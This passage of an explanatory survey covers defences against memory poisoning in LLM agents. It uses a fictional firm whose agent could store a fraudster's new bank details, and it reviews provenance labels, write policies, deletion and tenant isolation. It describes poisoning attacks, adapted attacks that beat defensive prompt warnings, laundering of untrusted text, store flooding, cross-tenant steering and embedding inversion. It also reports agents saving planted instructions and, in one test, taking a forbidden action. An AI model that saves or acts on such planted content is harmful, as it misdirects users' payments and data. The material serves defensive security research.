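Better models and better training data should improve all of these checks, but even a check that interpreted every entry correctly would make some errors, because a true entry and a false one can have the same form. Suppose Alder receives two emails about new bank details, one from Norwell, a supplier that really has changed banks, and one from a stranger impersonating another supplier. The agent proposes an entry for each, of the form "the account now ends 4417".

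1. A content check decides from the text of the entry.
2. Some hostile entries have the same text as honest ones.
3. The check must treat identical texts alike.
4. It therefore makes a mistake about one of them, by storing the lie or by rejecting the truth.

When the same text can be hostile or honest, rejecting it at random doesn't help. A check that rejects it with probability *p* catches a fraction *p* of the hostile copies and rejects the same fraction of the honest ones. Changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

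A company can still choose which error to risk by comparing their costs. If a false account number would cost $10,000 and a phone call to the supplier costs $20, the call is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above 0.2%. Alder should probably hold back every change of bank details, even if it looks innocent, and accept most claims about stationery without a call.

Content checks can still help, because the argument applies only to hostile entries that an honest user might also have written. Many hostile entries don't fit that description. Few businesses, for example, would honestly ask for copies of all their invoices to go to a stranger. A check that blocks such entries forces attackers to plant plausible claims instead, which may be less profitable or less likely to reach memory. In MPBench, plain false facts had the lowest write rate of any attack on OpenClaw.

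The second premise is also about particular texts, so it can't be used to estimate how much a check will miss. That depends on how often attackers can achieve their aims with sentences that honest people also write. In payment fraud they nearly always can, because changing bank details is ordinary.

### Looking beyond the entry

One solution is to give the check information beyond the text. For example, phoning Norwell on a known number separates the two cases completely, because the answer depends on whether Norwell changed banks. The argument's first premise is false for such a check, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

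Software can do some of this automatically. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) proposes countering forged records of an agent's past work by verifying what actually happened. It objects that checks on appearance assume a forgery looks unusual, when an attacker can make one look ordinary or plant so many that they become normal. The agent's software could check a claimed past success against its own log of actions. If a memory entry records that a payment went through last month without approval, but the log shows no such payment, the entry is false.

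As with the finance assistant's ledger, this check works only for facts that somebody has recorded. If a person has to confirm all other entries, they will soon approve them without reading them.

A contradiction check looks inside the memory store instead. The version in Gao and colleagues' experiment compares a proposed entry with each trusted memory and calculates

$$r=0.45\,a+0.35\,s+0.20\,u$$

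Here *a* measures how many words the two share, *s* is 1 if they conflict on something like an email or web address, and *u* is 1 if the entry uses update words such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects the entry if any comparison scores above 0.58.

Suppose Alder extended this check to account numbers. The entry about account 4417 shares most of its words with the one about 2290, so *a* might be 0.8. The numbers differ, so *s* is 1. Even without any update language, the score is 0.36 + 0.35 = 0.71, and the check rejects the entry. Norwell's genuine change would get the same score and also be rejected.

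This explains both the good result on single harmful entries and the drawback that came with it. A contradiction shows that something has changed, which is a good reason for a phone call, but not which version is true. The check also has nothing to compare against when a supplier is new, so it accepts the first account number whether it is right or wrong.

### Comparing related memories

Wei and colleagues developed A-MemGuard, which checks a memory against the agent's other memories. The check runs when the agent retrieves the memory, not before it is stored. Because the question is known by then, the check can catch entries that cause trouble only in that context.

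For each retrieved memory, a model works out how it would answer the question from that memory alone. The system reduces each answer's reasoning to a chain of entities and relations and scores how much that chain differs from the others. It drops memories that score above a threshold and saves their faulty reasoning as "lessons", which the agent consults before later actions. This is meant to keep the agent from using a past error as a precedent and repeating it.

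Suppose Alder's agent retrieves four entries about Norwell, three that list account 2290 and one that lists account 4417. Three of the four lines of reasoning lead to the old account, 2290, so A-MemGuard drops the fourth.

Wei and colleagues report that the system cut attack success by over 95%, with little loss in ordinary use. For an agent that answers questions about medical records, it cut attack success by over 97%. The reduction was smaller, at over 60%, for indirect attacks, in which the attacker only tricks the agent into saving something. Indirect attacks are closer to those an outsider could make on Alder.

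The method assumes, as Wei and colleagues state, that most records in memory are honest. It fails at Alder if the attacker sends several emails, or if the agent has already made payments to 4417 and saved a record of each. Most of the records then contain the false number, and A-MemGuard drops the true one. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports this failure when an attack floods the store with forged entries that agree with each other, although A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant only a few.

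*SMSR* (2026) describes how a voting system that counts answers by their exact wording can fail even without a hostile majority. If four of ten runs return "4417" and the other six return "I don't know" in six different wordings, "4417" wins with four votes. Counting answers by meaning removes this problem.

A single entry has no others to be checked against, so *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that used an adapted version of A-MemGuard, had to skip the comparison when only one record was available. When a user really does change banks, the first entry to record the change conflicts with the older ones, so the method will tend to reject correct new information until enough other entries repeat it.

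Two later tests suggest that such mistakes are common. *MAFIA* (2026), which presents an attack, ran the official A-MemGuard code on an agent's memory of medical queries, with the agent retrieving four records at a time. Of the retrieved records, the code flagged 72–81% of the hostile ones and 41–48% of the harmless ones. The agent could sometimes still answer from the remaining records, but *MAFIA* concludes that this false alarm rate rules out using A-MemGuard on its own.

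Li and colleagues compared A-MemGuard with no defence on the MPBench attacks, and separately on 1,540 questions about long, harmless conversations.

| Agent model | End-to-end rate, no defence | With A-MemGuard | Correct answers, no defence | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 26.7% | 13.1% | 50.2% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.8% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 7.1% | 50.4% | 19.7% |
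| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 18.7% | 44.2% | 20.1% |

Attack success fell by 18% to 55%, far less than 95%. On two of the models, the number of correct answers the agent gave also fell by more than half, probably because memories of a conversation contain different facts, so the one that answers the question often doesn't match the others.

Both tests come from researchers who stood to gain if A-MemGuard did badly, since one team was promoting an attack and the other a rival defence. But they used different data and both found that many legitimate memories were lost, so the claim that A-MemGuard loses little in ordinary use probably doesn't hold generally.

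Comparison might work better on evidence other than content. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks show up in the entries' metadata, which defences that read only content ignore. For example, a burst of similar entries from new accounts might look suspicious even if every sentence is plausible.

### Telling the model what not to save

A developer can also instruct the agent's own model to check memories. *Hidden in Memory* tested four versions of this on the models in its main experiment. The first added a plain warning to the system prompt against forming memories from instructions in outside content. The second automatically refined the warning over many rounds. The third put markers around outside text and told the model not to form memories from anything inside them. The fourth combined the plain warning with markers.

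The researchers ran their original attack and an adapted one, which they developed with access to the defended prompt. Each table cell gives the write rate for preference entries under the original attack, then under the adapted one.

| Model | No defence | Plain warning | Improved warning | Markers | Plain warning and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8 / 93.2% | 0.0 / 2.6% | 69.6 / 84.0% | 16.0 / 26.4% |
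| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6 / 90.4% | 1.2 / 15.2% | 4.6 / 4.8% | 1.8 / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0 / 6.6% | 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6 / 98.8% | 6.2 / 64.6% | 4.8 / 3.2% | 3.4 / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4 / 96.6% | 0.4 / 25.2% | 78.8 / 67.4% | 68.2 / 56.4% |

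The same few sentences that stopped every attack on Gemini made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. The improved warning seemed almost completely effective against the original attack, but adapting the attack raised Kimi's write rate from 6% to 65%. Markers held up well on Kimi but badly on DeepSeek. Results for action entries were similar, and Kimi's write rate under the improved warning rose from 2.5% to 37.5%.

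A developer who tested all four defences and picked the best for each model would get better results than the average. For five of the six models, at least one defence kept the write rate below 4% under both attacks. DeepSeek's best result was 25%. But these defences were picked after the results were known, and the adapted attack wasn't always the stronger one, so a more persistent attacker might do better. All of the attacks also contained a hidden request to save something, so the tests didn't measure how the same warnings would deal with a plain false statement.

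The researchers also had a separate model scan each document for the hostile passage so that it could be removed, and the best scanner scored above 0.96 at locating it. They then trained small classifiers on the internal numbers a model produces while reading. With only 125 training documents, these reached an AUROC above 0.95, meaning they ranked a random hostile document above a random harmless one more than 95% of the time. The signal is strong, but using it requires access to the model's internals. An AUROC also doesn't give the false alarm rate at a chosen threshold, which is what matters when hostile documents are rare.

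Neither warning stopped the models from saving what a user directly asked them to save. But much of an agent's useful memory comes from inferred writes rather than direct ones, including facts in documents that the user never mentions. A model that follows the markers will save nothing from a supplier's letter, whatever the letter says. Because this rule depends on the source of the text, it would exclude Norwell's genuine change of bank along with the false one.

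## Checking where a memory came from and what it may authorise

Software can save an entry from outside text, record where it came from, and limit what the agent can do because of it. It can then treat two entries with identical text differently if they came from different sources, which a content check can't do. A stricter rule against saving anything from outside text would protect Alder from a fraudster's email, but the agent would also never learn that a supplier really had changed banks.

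### Recording the source

The software around the model has to record where each entry came from. Zhan and colleagues found that models are poor at keeping track of sources, and an attacker can write "the user has confirmed this" in an email. The software's record is more reliable than the text because the software itself fetched the email from a mail server and received the bookkeeper's message through the chat window.

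Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, builds a defence called TMA-NM on this evidence. A program outside the model, the monitor, gives every new entry one of four origins: user, trusted tool, agent or outside source. It chooses the origin by the channel the text arrived on and ignores the wording. The origin determines how the agent can use the entry. An entry from the user or a trusted tool can justify a consequential action, such as a payment. The agent's own notes can inform such an action but can't justify it. Text from outside can't justify any action, though the agent may still mention it along with its source.

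The software must also save the label with the entry. Earlier defences tracked untrusted data through an agent, a technique called information-flow control, but only within one session. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a test in which an agent saved a financial forecast in one session and copied it into a report in the next. FIDES, one of those earlier defences, had no record of the forecast's source once the first session ended, so it couldn't connect the two events. NeuroTaint, the paper's own system, connected them because it had stored the label with the forecast.

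### Labels for summaries

Suppose Alder's bookkeeper types "we pay Norwell on the first of the month", and the agent also reads a web page claiming that Norwell gives a 2% discount on payments to its new account. The agent saves both claims in one summary: "Alder pays Norwell on the first, and gets 2% off for using the new account". The safe rule is to give the summary the trust label of its least trusted input, so the whole summary counts as untrusted, even though half of it came from the bookkeeper.

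Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, express this with numbers from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so that a higher number means less trust. The label *L* of a new entry *c* depends on its inputs *p*:

$$L(c)=\max_{p\,:\,w(p,c)>\tau}L(p)$$

Here *w* is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much an input influenced the new entry. The system ignores inputs whose *w* is below the threshold *τ*. The bookkeeper's message has label 0 and the web page has label 3. If both pass the threshold, the summary gets label max(0, 3) = 3.

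Ouyang and Hou tested this over two sessions. In the first, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document and saved the summary. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and proposed sending an email based on it. A simpler defence that checked only who had written the entry allowed the email, because the agent had saved the summary under the user's name. MemLineage had kept the summary's link to the vendor's document, so it blocked the email. Most of these tests used scripted behaviour instead of a live model. In a small live trial, GPT-5.3 Codex took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

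Attackers have several ways to make untrusted text look trusted, which Louck calls laundering. The agent may rewrite a stranger's email in its own words. A trusted tool may return the attacker's text, as when Alder's document search finds that email. The attacker may also send several messages that support each other. Louck tested five approaches on eight models:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Honest but uncorroborated actions taken without asking |
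|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Following derivation links | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Information-flow control within a session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

TMA-NM's zeros for attacks follow almost directly from its assumptions, because the benchmark's origin labels were correct and the rival defences were Louck's own versions of each type. The last column shows that TMA-NM always stopped to ask when an honest action relied on an outside source alone. Louck's claim of "full legitimate utility" leaves out these cases and covers only honest actions backed by independent trusted sources.

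A test with Mem0 is more informative, because Mem0 rewrites text when it stores it. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 episodes without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. TMA-NM also allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions. The monitor kept its own record of origins, so Mem0's rewriting couldn't alter that record.

### When most of the store becomes untrusted

The lowest-label rule can make much of a memory store unusable for actions. Suppose a fraction *q* of the texts an agent reads come from outsiders, and each new entry depends on *n* texts drawn independently. The share of new entries labelled untrusted is then

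$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If 5% of the texts come from outsiders, an entry based on one text has a 5% chance of being untrusted. With 20 texts the chance is 64%, and with 50 it is 92%. Alder's agent spends much of its day reading other people's emails, so its share of outside text would be far above 5%.

*AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, links each memory entry to the particular texts that support it. It rejects labelling a whole session by its least trusted source, because a single web excerpt would then make every memory from the session untrusted. With these links, Alder's agent could save the payment date and the discount as two entries, and only the discount would be untrusted.

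The software must work out which texts support which memory entry, and an attacker can write text that makes this unclear. *AgentKernel* accepts this risk and relies on separate limits on what the agent's tools can do.

MemLineage's threshold carries a similar risk, which grows with repeated summarising. In one of Ouyang and Hou's scenarios, the estimated influence is 0.9 for the first summary and falls by 30% with each further one, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label disappears at the fifth summary. If no input passes the threshold, MemLineage labels the new entry trusted. This default is permissive in security terms, although Ouyang and Hou call it conservative. They acknowledge that an attacker could exploit it, and that operators can switch the default to untrusted if they accept more false alarms.

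Louck tested a strict default in a defence that follows derivation links. When the defence refused every action of unclear provenance, the share of legitimate actions of this kind that went ahead fell from 100% to 0%. The strict default stopped attacks that relied on the agent's own summaries, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still worked. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) treats this as an open research problem because models paraphrase and combine their inputs, and distrusting everything derived from outside text could block much of an agent's useful work.

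### Permission to inform and permission to authorise

Labelling a memory as untrusted limits an agent's usefulness less if the label restricts only actions. Alder's agent can store "an email says Norwell's account now ends 4417, not confirmed" and show that to anyone who asks about Norwell, but it must not send money to the account ending 4417 based on the email. A program between the model and the payment tool has to enforce this rule, because the model could overlook a warning in its prompt.

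Ouyang and Hou write such rules for each detail of an action. For example, a payment's recipient can come from a trusted bill or a fresh user request. An outsider's to-do item can appear in the prompt but can't supply the recipient. If the model proposes a recipient from the wrong source, the program can refuse, ask the user, or substitute a value from a trusted source.

The researchers tested MemLineage on six banking cases from AgentDojo, a public test suite for prompt injection. One attack succeeded against the undefended agent, and all six did when the researchers set it up to trust what its tools returned. MemLineage stopped every attack in both setups. In the ordinary setup, the agent completed the user's task in five cases with substitution, four with refusal and two with no defence.

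Six cases are too few to rank the options, but for bank details, asking somebody is safer than substitution. Substitution would send Alder's payment to 2290, which is right if the email was a fraud, but Norwell may have closed that account.

Louck allows an action based on an untrusted entry only if two independent trusted sources, such as an internal register and a confirmation from the bank, support the value, or if the user approves that particular action. The approval covers one payment with a fixed account and amount. If the account number changes afterwards, the approval no longer applies.

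*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps untrusted memories away from the model that takes actions. A separate model with no access to tools reads them, and the acting model receives only a reference, which it can pass on but not open. Before releasing the contents or using them in a sensitive action, the software asks for confirmation, showing the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. Jiang and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one the user typed or approved for that tool. The proof covers only permission, so an approved account number can still be wrong.

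Restricting the actions a memory can authorise does little to stop it from influencing an agent's answers. Louck reports that untrusted memories continued to bias what agents told users under every defence tested, including TMA-NM. A stationery shop that planted a flattering note couldn't get Alder's agent to place an order, but the agent might still recommend the shop to someone who then orders from it.

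### Other controls on stored entries

Developers can combine origin labels with several other controls:

| Control | What it does | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow write policy | Saves only certain kinds of entry, or only from certain sources | Standing instructions from strangers | Plausible false facts of a permitted kind |
| Quarantine | Keeps a doubtful entry out of retrieval until someone reviews it | Any hostile entry that raised a flag | Entries that raised no flag |
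| User confirmation | Shows a person the value and its source before use | Values the person knows or can check | Anything a hurried or deceived person approves |
| Expiry | Removes an entry after a set time | Entries waiting for a rare occasion | Entries used early, and newer copies |
| Signed entries | Attaches a code showing who wrote the entry and whether anyone changed it | Forgery and tampering | False text that the agent saved itself |

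Signatures would have helped against MemoryTrap, in which a script overwrote Claude Code's notes, as long as the script couldn't reach the signing key. They don't help against the email to Alder, because the agent itself wrote the entry and would sign it. In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, signatures alone stopped one attack out of three.

Expiry limits the number of sessions in which an entry can be used. In the earlier example, with a write rate of 40% and retrieval and use rates of 50% each, an attack had about a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent sessions. Removing the entry after three sessions lowers that chance to 23%. But a record of a payment to 4417 is a new entry with a new date, so it would outlast the original unless it were given the same expiry date.

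Broad restrictions can make agents less useful. Jiang and colleagues tested agents with a searchable memory on four models. They found that banning untrusted tools cut attack success from as much as 80% to zero, but also lowered the average score on useful tasks from 68–99% to 32–67%.

### A write policy that considers the source

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested narrower write policies against hostile emails and calendar invitations. They ran 16 attack scenarios against five memory systems, each tested with four models. Without a defence, the average write rate was 98% and the average use rate was about 60%.

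Their defence, AM-Sentry, has three write policies. The loosest asks a language model only whether an entry will be useful. In the middle policy, a model also scores the entry's type *t* and origin *o*, and the software rejects the entry if

$$t\,(1-o)\ge 0.6$$

An instruction has a type score of 1.0, a workflow 0.7, contact information 0.1 and a plain fact 0. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. The policy rejects an instruction in such an email, which scores 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, but a workflow scores 0.56 and just passes. If the model treats Norwell's new account number as contact information, the number scores only 0.08. The policy also requires an entry to be useful enough, but an account number easily meets that requirement, so the fraud would get through.

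Under the strictest policy, one model applies a seven-point checklist, including whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then looks for signs that an attacker manipulated the first model. This policy cut the average write rate to 15% on GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, the rate was still 77%.

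AM-Sentry can also have a model recheck entries at retrieval. With the strictest policy, the recheck brought the end-to-end rate below 12% on average for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama.

The measured loss in performance was small. The researchers gave the agents a simulated working week of emails, meetings and invitations, then tested whether they could recall and act on what they had learned, including facts that had changed during the week. For A-MEM, the match between the agent's answers and the reference answers, scored from 0 to 1, mostly fell by 0.01 to 0.04. But because the score is averaged over a whole week, it may not show the loss of a few important entries. For example, a business seldom receives a genuine change of bank details, so a policy could reject all of them and barely affect the score.

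The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition. The middle policy also leaves the origin score to a model that reads the attacker's text, whereas Louck's monitor assigns the origin outside the model. An attacker who knew the scoring rules would probably start by imitating a trusted sender.

### A vendor's proposal for risk scores

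In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Syed Hassan Faizan, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, proposes a simpler system that adds up warning signs into a risk score for each memory. The software stores each memory with its source, its date and whether the user has confirmed it. Wording such as "from now on" adds 30 points to the score, as does a contact or web domain the organisation has never seen. A conflict with an existing memory adds 40, and a change to a sensitive category such as banking details adds 20. An unknown web page also counts as riskier than a company wiki. Depending on the score, the software can reject the memory, quarantine it, ask the user or mark it untrusted.

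The entry about account 4417 would get 40 points for the conflict and 20 for the category. Norwell's genuine change of bank would also get 60 points, so rejecting entries at that score would be harmful, but checking them with a phone call would be fine.

Faizan reports no measured results. An accompanying program, which he presents as a proof of concept, uses different rules. It adds 25 points for any unconfirmed memory and 25 for words such as "vendor" or "contact", and it refuses to rely on a memory that reaches 50. It would therefore reject an unconfirmed note that "the Norwell contact is away on Fridays", which shows how easily such scores can block harmless memories. TechRadar adds that scoring makes poisoning harder for the attacker but doesn't change how the agent treats an entry that gets through.

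### When the label is right and the memory is still dangerous

Suppose Alder treats its supplier register as a trusted tool, and a thief breaks into the register and changes Norwell's account number. The monitor will label the false number trusted. Louck argues that requiring two independent sources limits the damage from any one compromised channel. But Louck's procedure applies that requirement only when the value depends on an untrusted entry, so a number straight from the hacked register would pass without a second source. Louck acknowledges elsewhere that a fully compromised trusted tool is the main remaining risk. Alder could address this by requiring a second source for every new account number, including those from trusted tools, though this would mean more checks.

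A deceived user is harder to deal with. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini, the user typed only "yes" and the facts came from a document, so a monitor that traced the facts would give them the document's label. A "Summarize with AI" link is more difficult because the whole request arrives as the user's message, and the software would have to record that a link had filled it in. If Alder's bookkeeper believes the fraudulent email and types "remember that Norwell's account ends 4417", the correct origin is the user. PerMIT would also treat the number as trusted, because the bookkeeper typed it. Only outside evidence, such as a call to Norwell, would reveal the fraud.

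An agent's records of its own work can be accurate and still help the attacker. If the agent pays the wrong account and notes "paid Norwell's March invoice to 4417", the note will match the payment in its log. The lowest-label rule handles this case because the account number came from a stranger, so the note inherits the stranger's label.

But hostile text can also steer a task without any of its words appearing in the saved memory. An email might persuade the agent to skip a second approval, and the agent might then save "paid without second approval, no problems". Software that traces particular values from the email would find none in the note. Labelling notes by everything in the context window would mark this one as untrusted, but also many legitimate ones. PerMIT avoids the problem as long as nobody releases the email to the acting model.

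Most of these designs eventually ask a person for approval, and that person may stop reading the requests if there are too many. Jiang and colleagues simulated the number of requests but left measuring human review effort to future work. In a simulated community of 120 users with 122 shared entries, relying on other people's approvals reduced the number each user had to give by an average of 2.36, or 38%, from about six to about four. The simulations did not measure how carefully users read the remaining requests, but they did show that the risk rises when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

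When an agent asks for approval less often, each mistaken approval can do more harm. Once a user approves account 4417 for the payment tool, PerMIT lets the agent use that account with the tool again without asking, even for a different amount. Under Louck's rule, a mistaken approval covers only one payment, but the user faces more requests and may approve them less carefully.

A language model can review the requests instead. In PerMIT, when the reviewer came from the same model family as the acting model, no attack succeeded, and a score combining seven useful abilities was 1 to 7 points lower than with a reviewer that was always right. With a small reviewer, Qwen 3.5 4B, the score was 6 to 40 points lower. The absence of successful attacks is limited evidence of security, because at most 10% succeeded even when the reviewer approved everything. The success rates also come in steps of five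 points, which suggests about 20 attempts per setting, and zero successes in 20 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of around 14%.

### Finding and deleting what came from a bad entry

Suppose Norwell tells Alder that it never changed banks. Deleting the entry about 4417 would leave the payment record, and perhaps a monthly summary that lists 4417 as Norwell's account. If the software recorded each entry's inputs, an operator can start from the fraudulent email, find every entry that used it, then every entry that used those, and so on until there are no more. The operator can delete entries that depend only on the email. The monthly summary also contains legitimate information, so the agent should rewrite it without the bad inputs.

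Tracing what was derived from a harmful entry matters for skills too. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent learned new skills from old ones. Deleting the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also deleting every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

Such a search can also remove a lot of legitimate memory. Lin and colleagues report results for LinEra, a system that treats everything visible to the model when it wrote an entry as an input to that entry. Deleting 1% of the turns in a set of conversations erased 3.8% of the derived memories when each came from four turns, but 73% when each summarised a whole session. The formula for the spread of untrusted labels uses the same arithmetic and gives nearly the same figure for four turns, 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%.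 Before the system rebuilt any memories, the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn memories and from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries. Writing each memory from a small piece of text therefore reduces how much legitimate memory is labelled untrusted or deleted during clean-up.

Links between entries don't lead to every copy of a memory. Lin and colleagues warn that deleted content can survive in search indexes, logs and saved working summaries, and that restoring an old backup can bring it back unless the system reapplies later deletions. Deletion also can't recover money the agent has already sent. If MemLineage's threshold caused it to miss a link when assigning a label, a later search using the same threshold would miss that link too.

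An operator therefore has to test whether a deletion worked. Lin and colleagues recommend asking the agent direct and reworded questions about the entry before and after deleting it. The questions beforehand are necessary because an agent that never retrieved the entry would also pass the test afterwards.

The survey lists this test among five requirements for a memory system, along with authorised writes, traceable sources, retrieval limited to permitted users, and rollback. It then compares the 2025 descriptions of two systems. Mem0 tracks changes to its memories but specifies no dedicated procedure for authorising writes or rolling them back. MemOS, which some of the survey's authors helped to develop, describes source records, access scopes, snapshots and rollback. The survey treats these features as starting points and says that somebody still has to test whether source records survive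 every summary, write permissions withstand an attacker, and deleting a memory also removes copies derived from it.

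## Why a shared vector store must check ownership as well as similarity

Alder and Birch keep their notes in one database, and both firms buy from Norwell. Suppose Birch's agent has saved "Norwell gives Birch 12% off until June", with the embedding (0.96, 0.28). Someone at Alder asks which account to pay Norwell into, and the question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), as before. A search of the whole database gives these scores:

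- Alder's "Norwell's account ends 2290": 0.96
- Birch's "Norwell gives Birch 12% off until June": 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.936
- Alder's "the office closes on Fridays": 0.60

With *k* = 2, Birch's discount goes into the prompt of Alder's agent, even though nobody attacked the system and the search worked as designed. If the search had considered only Alder's entries, the office hours would have come second. Including them wouldn't help Alder's bookkeeper, but it wouldn't harm Birch.

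### Relevant and permitted

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, require every result to be both relevant to the question and permitted for the person asking. For a query *q*, a user *u* and a store *D*, a secure search returns

$$\{d\in D:\ \text{relevance}(q,d)>\theta\ \wedge\ P(u,d)=\text{permit}\}$$

Here *θ* is the minimum relevance, *P* is the access policy, and ∧ means "and". A top-k search can apply the same rule by ranking only the entries the policy permits.

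Similarity ranking can't check ownership, however good the embedding model is, because the score depends only on wording. If two tenants, Alder and Birch, have each saved "Norwell invoices on the first of the month", both entries get the same score for every query, but Alder is allowed to read only its own.

Raising the minimum score doesn't reliably prevent leaks. A threshold of 0.95 would have kept Birch's discount out of Alder's prompt, but it would also exclude Alder's own entries that matched the question loosely and admit any Birch entry that matched the question well. Adding the owner's name to each text before embedding it would probably move the two firms' entries apart and make a leak less likely, but some of Birch's entries would still outrank some of Alder's. Keyword search has the same problem, as Arceo and Narsing point out, because it also ranks by relevance.

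### Reading and steering

An unfiltered search can let one tenant read another's data, as Alder did with Birch's discount. It can also let one tenant's entry change how another tenant's agent behaves.

A curious tenant can deliberately search for another tenant's data. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in a common standard for connecting models to tools, describes a tenant who words a query so that its embedding lies close to another tenant's data. Alder's bookkeeper could do this without any special skill by asking, "What discount does Norwell give?"

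In steering, one tenant's entry influences another tenant's agent because the entry lies close to the second tenant's questions. Suppose the fraudulent email about account 4417 goes to Birch, and Birch's agent saves the account number. Checks on Alder's incoming mail can't catch the email because Alder never receives it. If the search ignores ownership, Alder's agent can still retrieve the number and pay the thief.

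A thief could even skip the email, sign up as a customer and tell the agent to remember the false number. A provenance check would correctly record that the entry came from a user, but that user wasn't one of Alder's. An origin label such as "user" is therefore little use in a shared store unless the software also records whose user it was.

To prevent steering, the store must control writes as well as searches. If Birch can save an entry with Alder's name in the owner field, even a filter that works perfectly will return that entry to Alder. A-MEM may also revise the existing notes most similar to a new one. If its search for similar notes covers the whole store, a new note from Birch could change one of Alder's notes, and the changed note would still have Alder's label.

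Tenant isolation does not prevent poisoning through an email that a stranger sends to Alder itself. The resulting memory entry belongs to Alder, so it passes the ownership filter.

### What an embedding reveals

Recent experiments suggest that it is unsafe to encrypt the text of every entry but leave the embeddings readable. A developer might do this assuming that a list of numbers reveals little.

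Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to improve the guess. The second model compares the guess's embedding with the original embedding and revises the wording, up to five times. The attacker needs to know which embedding model was used and be able to run it on their own texts, which anyone can do with a commercial service. Training for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small took about two and a half days on five GPUs.

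The researchers tried the attack on texts of 60 to 80 characters, a plausible length for a memory entry. The table shows how many they recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capitalization and white space.

| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base (an older open model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
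| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Many of the inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose were also close in meaning to the original. An attacker trying to learn about a medical condition or a discount may not need the exact wording.

The health figure may overstate the general danger. The health prompts often follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which a model can complete easily. The researchers didn't test how much their models could guess without the right embedding, or measure how well the models recovered names and numbers. An attacker with the embedding of "Norwell's account ends 2290" might learn that the entry is about Norwell's account but get the digits wrong.

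The method dates from 2023, when, according to Elaasar and Lopes, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in their best setting. The lower 2026 figures come from different texts and settings, so they aren't evidence that newer embeddings are safer.

The attack has also become easier to mount. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need a new model for each type of embedding and uses far fewer queries. On emails from the energy company Enron, it had a leakage rate above 80% for every embedding model tested, and it still worked when the researchers added a little random noise to the embeddings. But according to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all the reconstruction attacks it reviews need either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings.

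Encrypting the embeddings also helps, but it may not hide everything about their content. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) shows that someone observing an encrypted vector search can learn sensitive information from which records the search returns together.

Most attackers who get into a memory store won't need to recover text from embeddings, because the text is usually stored next to them. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in retrieval systems, warns that weak permission settings can expose both. Recovering text matters most for copies of the embeddings stored without the text, such as those in a log or a search index at another company. Developers should protect those copies as carefully as the original text.

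### Four ways to keep tenants apart

Developers usually separate tenants in one of four ways, and some products combine them.

| Design | Where the rule is enforced | What breaks it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate database or collection for each tenant | In the connection to the tenant's own store | Stolen credentials, or a request sent to the wrong store | Every store needs its own resources |
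| Partition or namespace for each tenant | In the name that the application sends with a request | The wrong name | Limits on how many a system can hold |
| Metadata filter | In a condition that the application adds to a search | A missing or wrong condition | Wasted searching through other tenants' entries |
| Row-level security | In the database, on every ordinary query | Privileged accounts, or the wrong identity | Policies to maintain, and a shared index |

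**Separate stores** give the strongest protection, because a search of Alder's database can't return entries stored in another tenant's database. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports that no attack prompt extracted another tenant's data from a system built this way. It also tests two ways to bypass the separation: stolen credentials for a tenant's database and logs that several tenants share.

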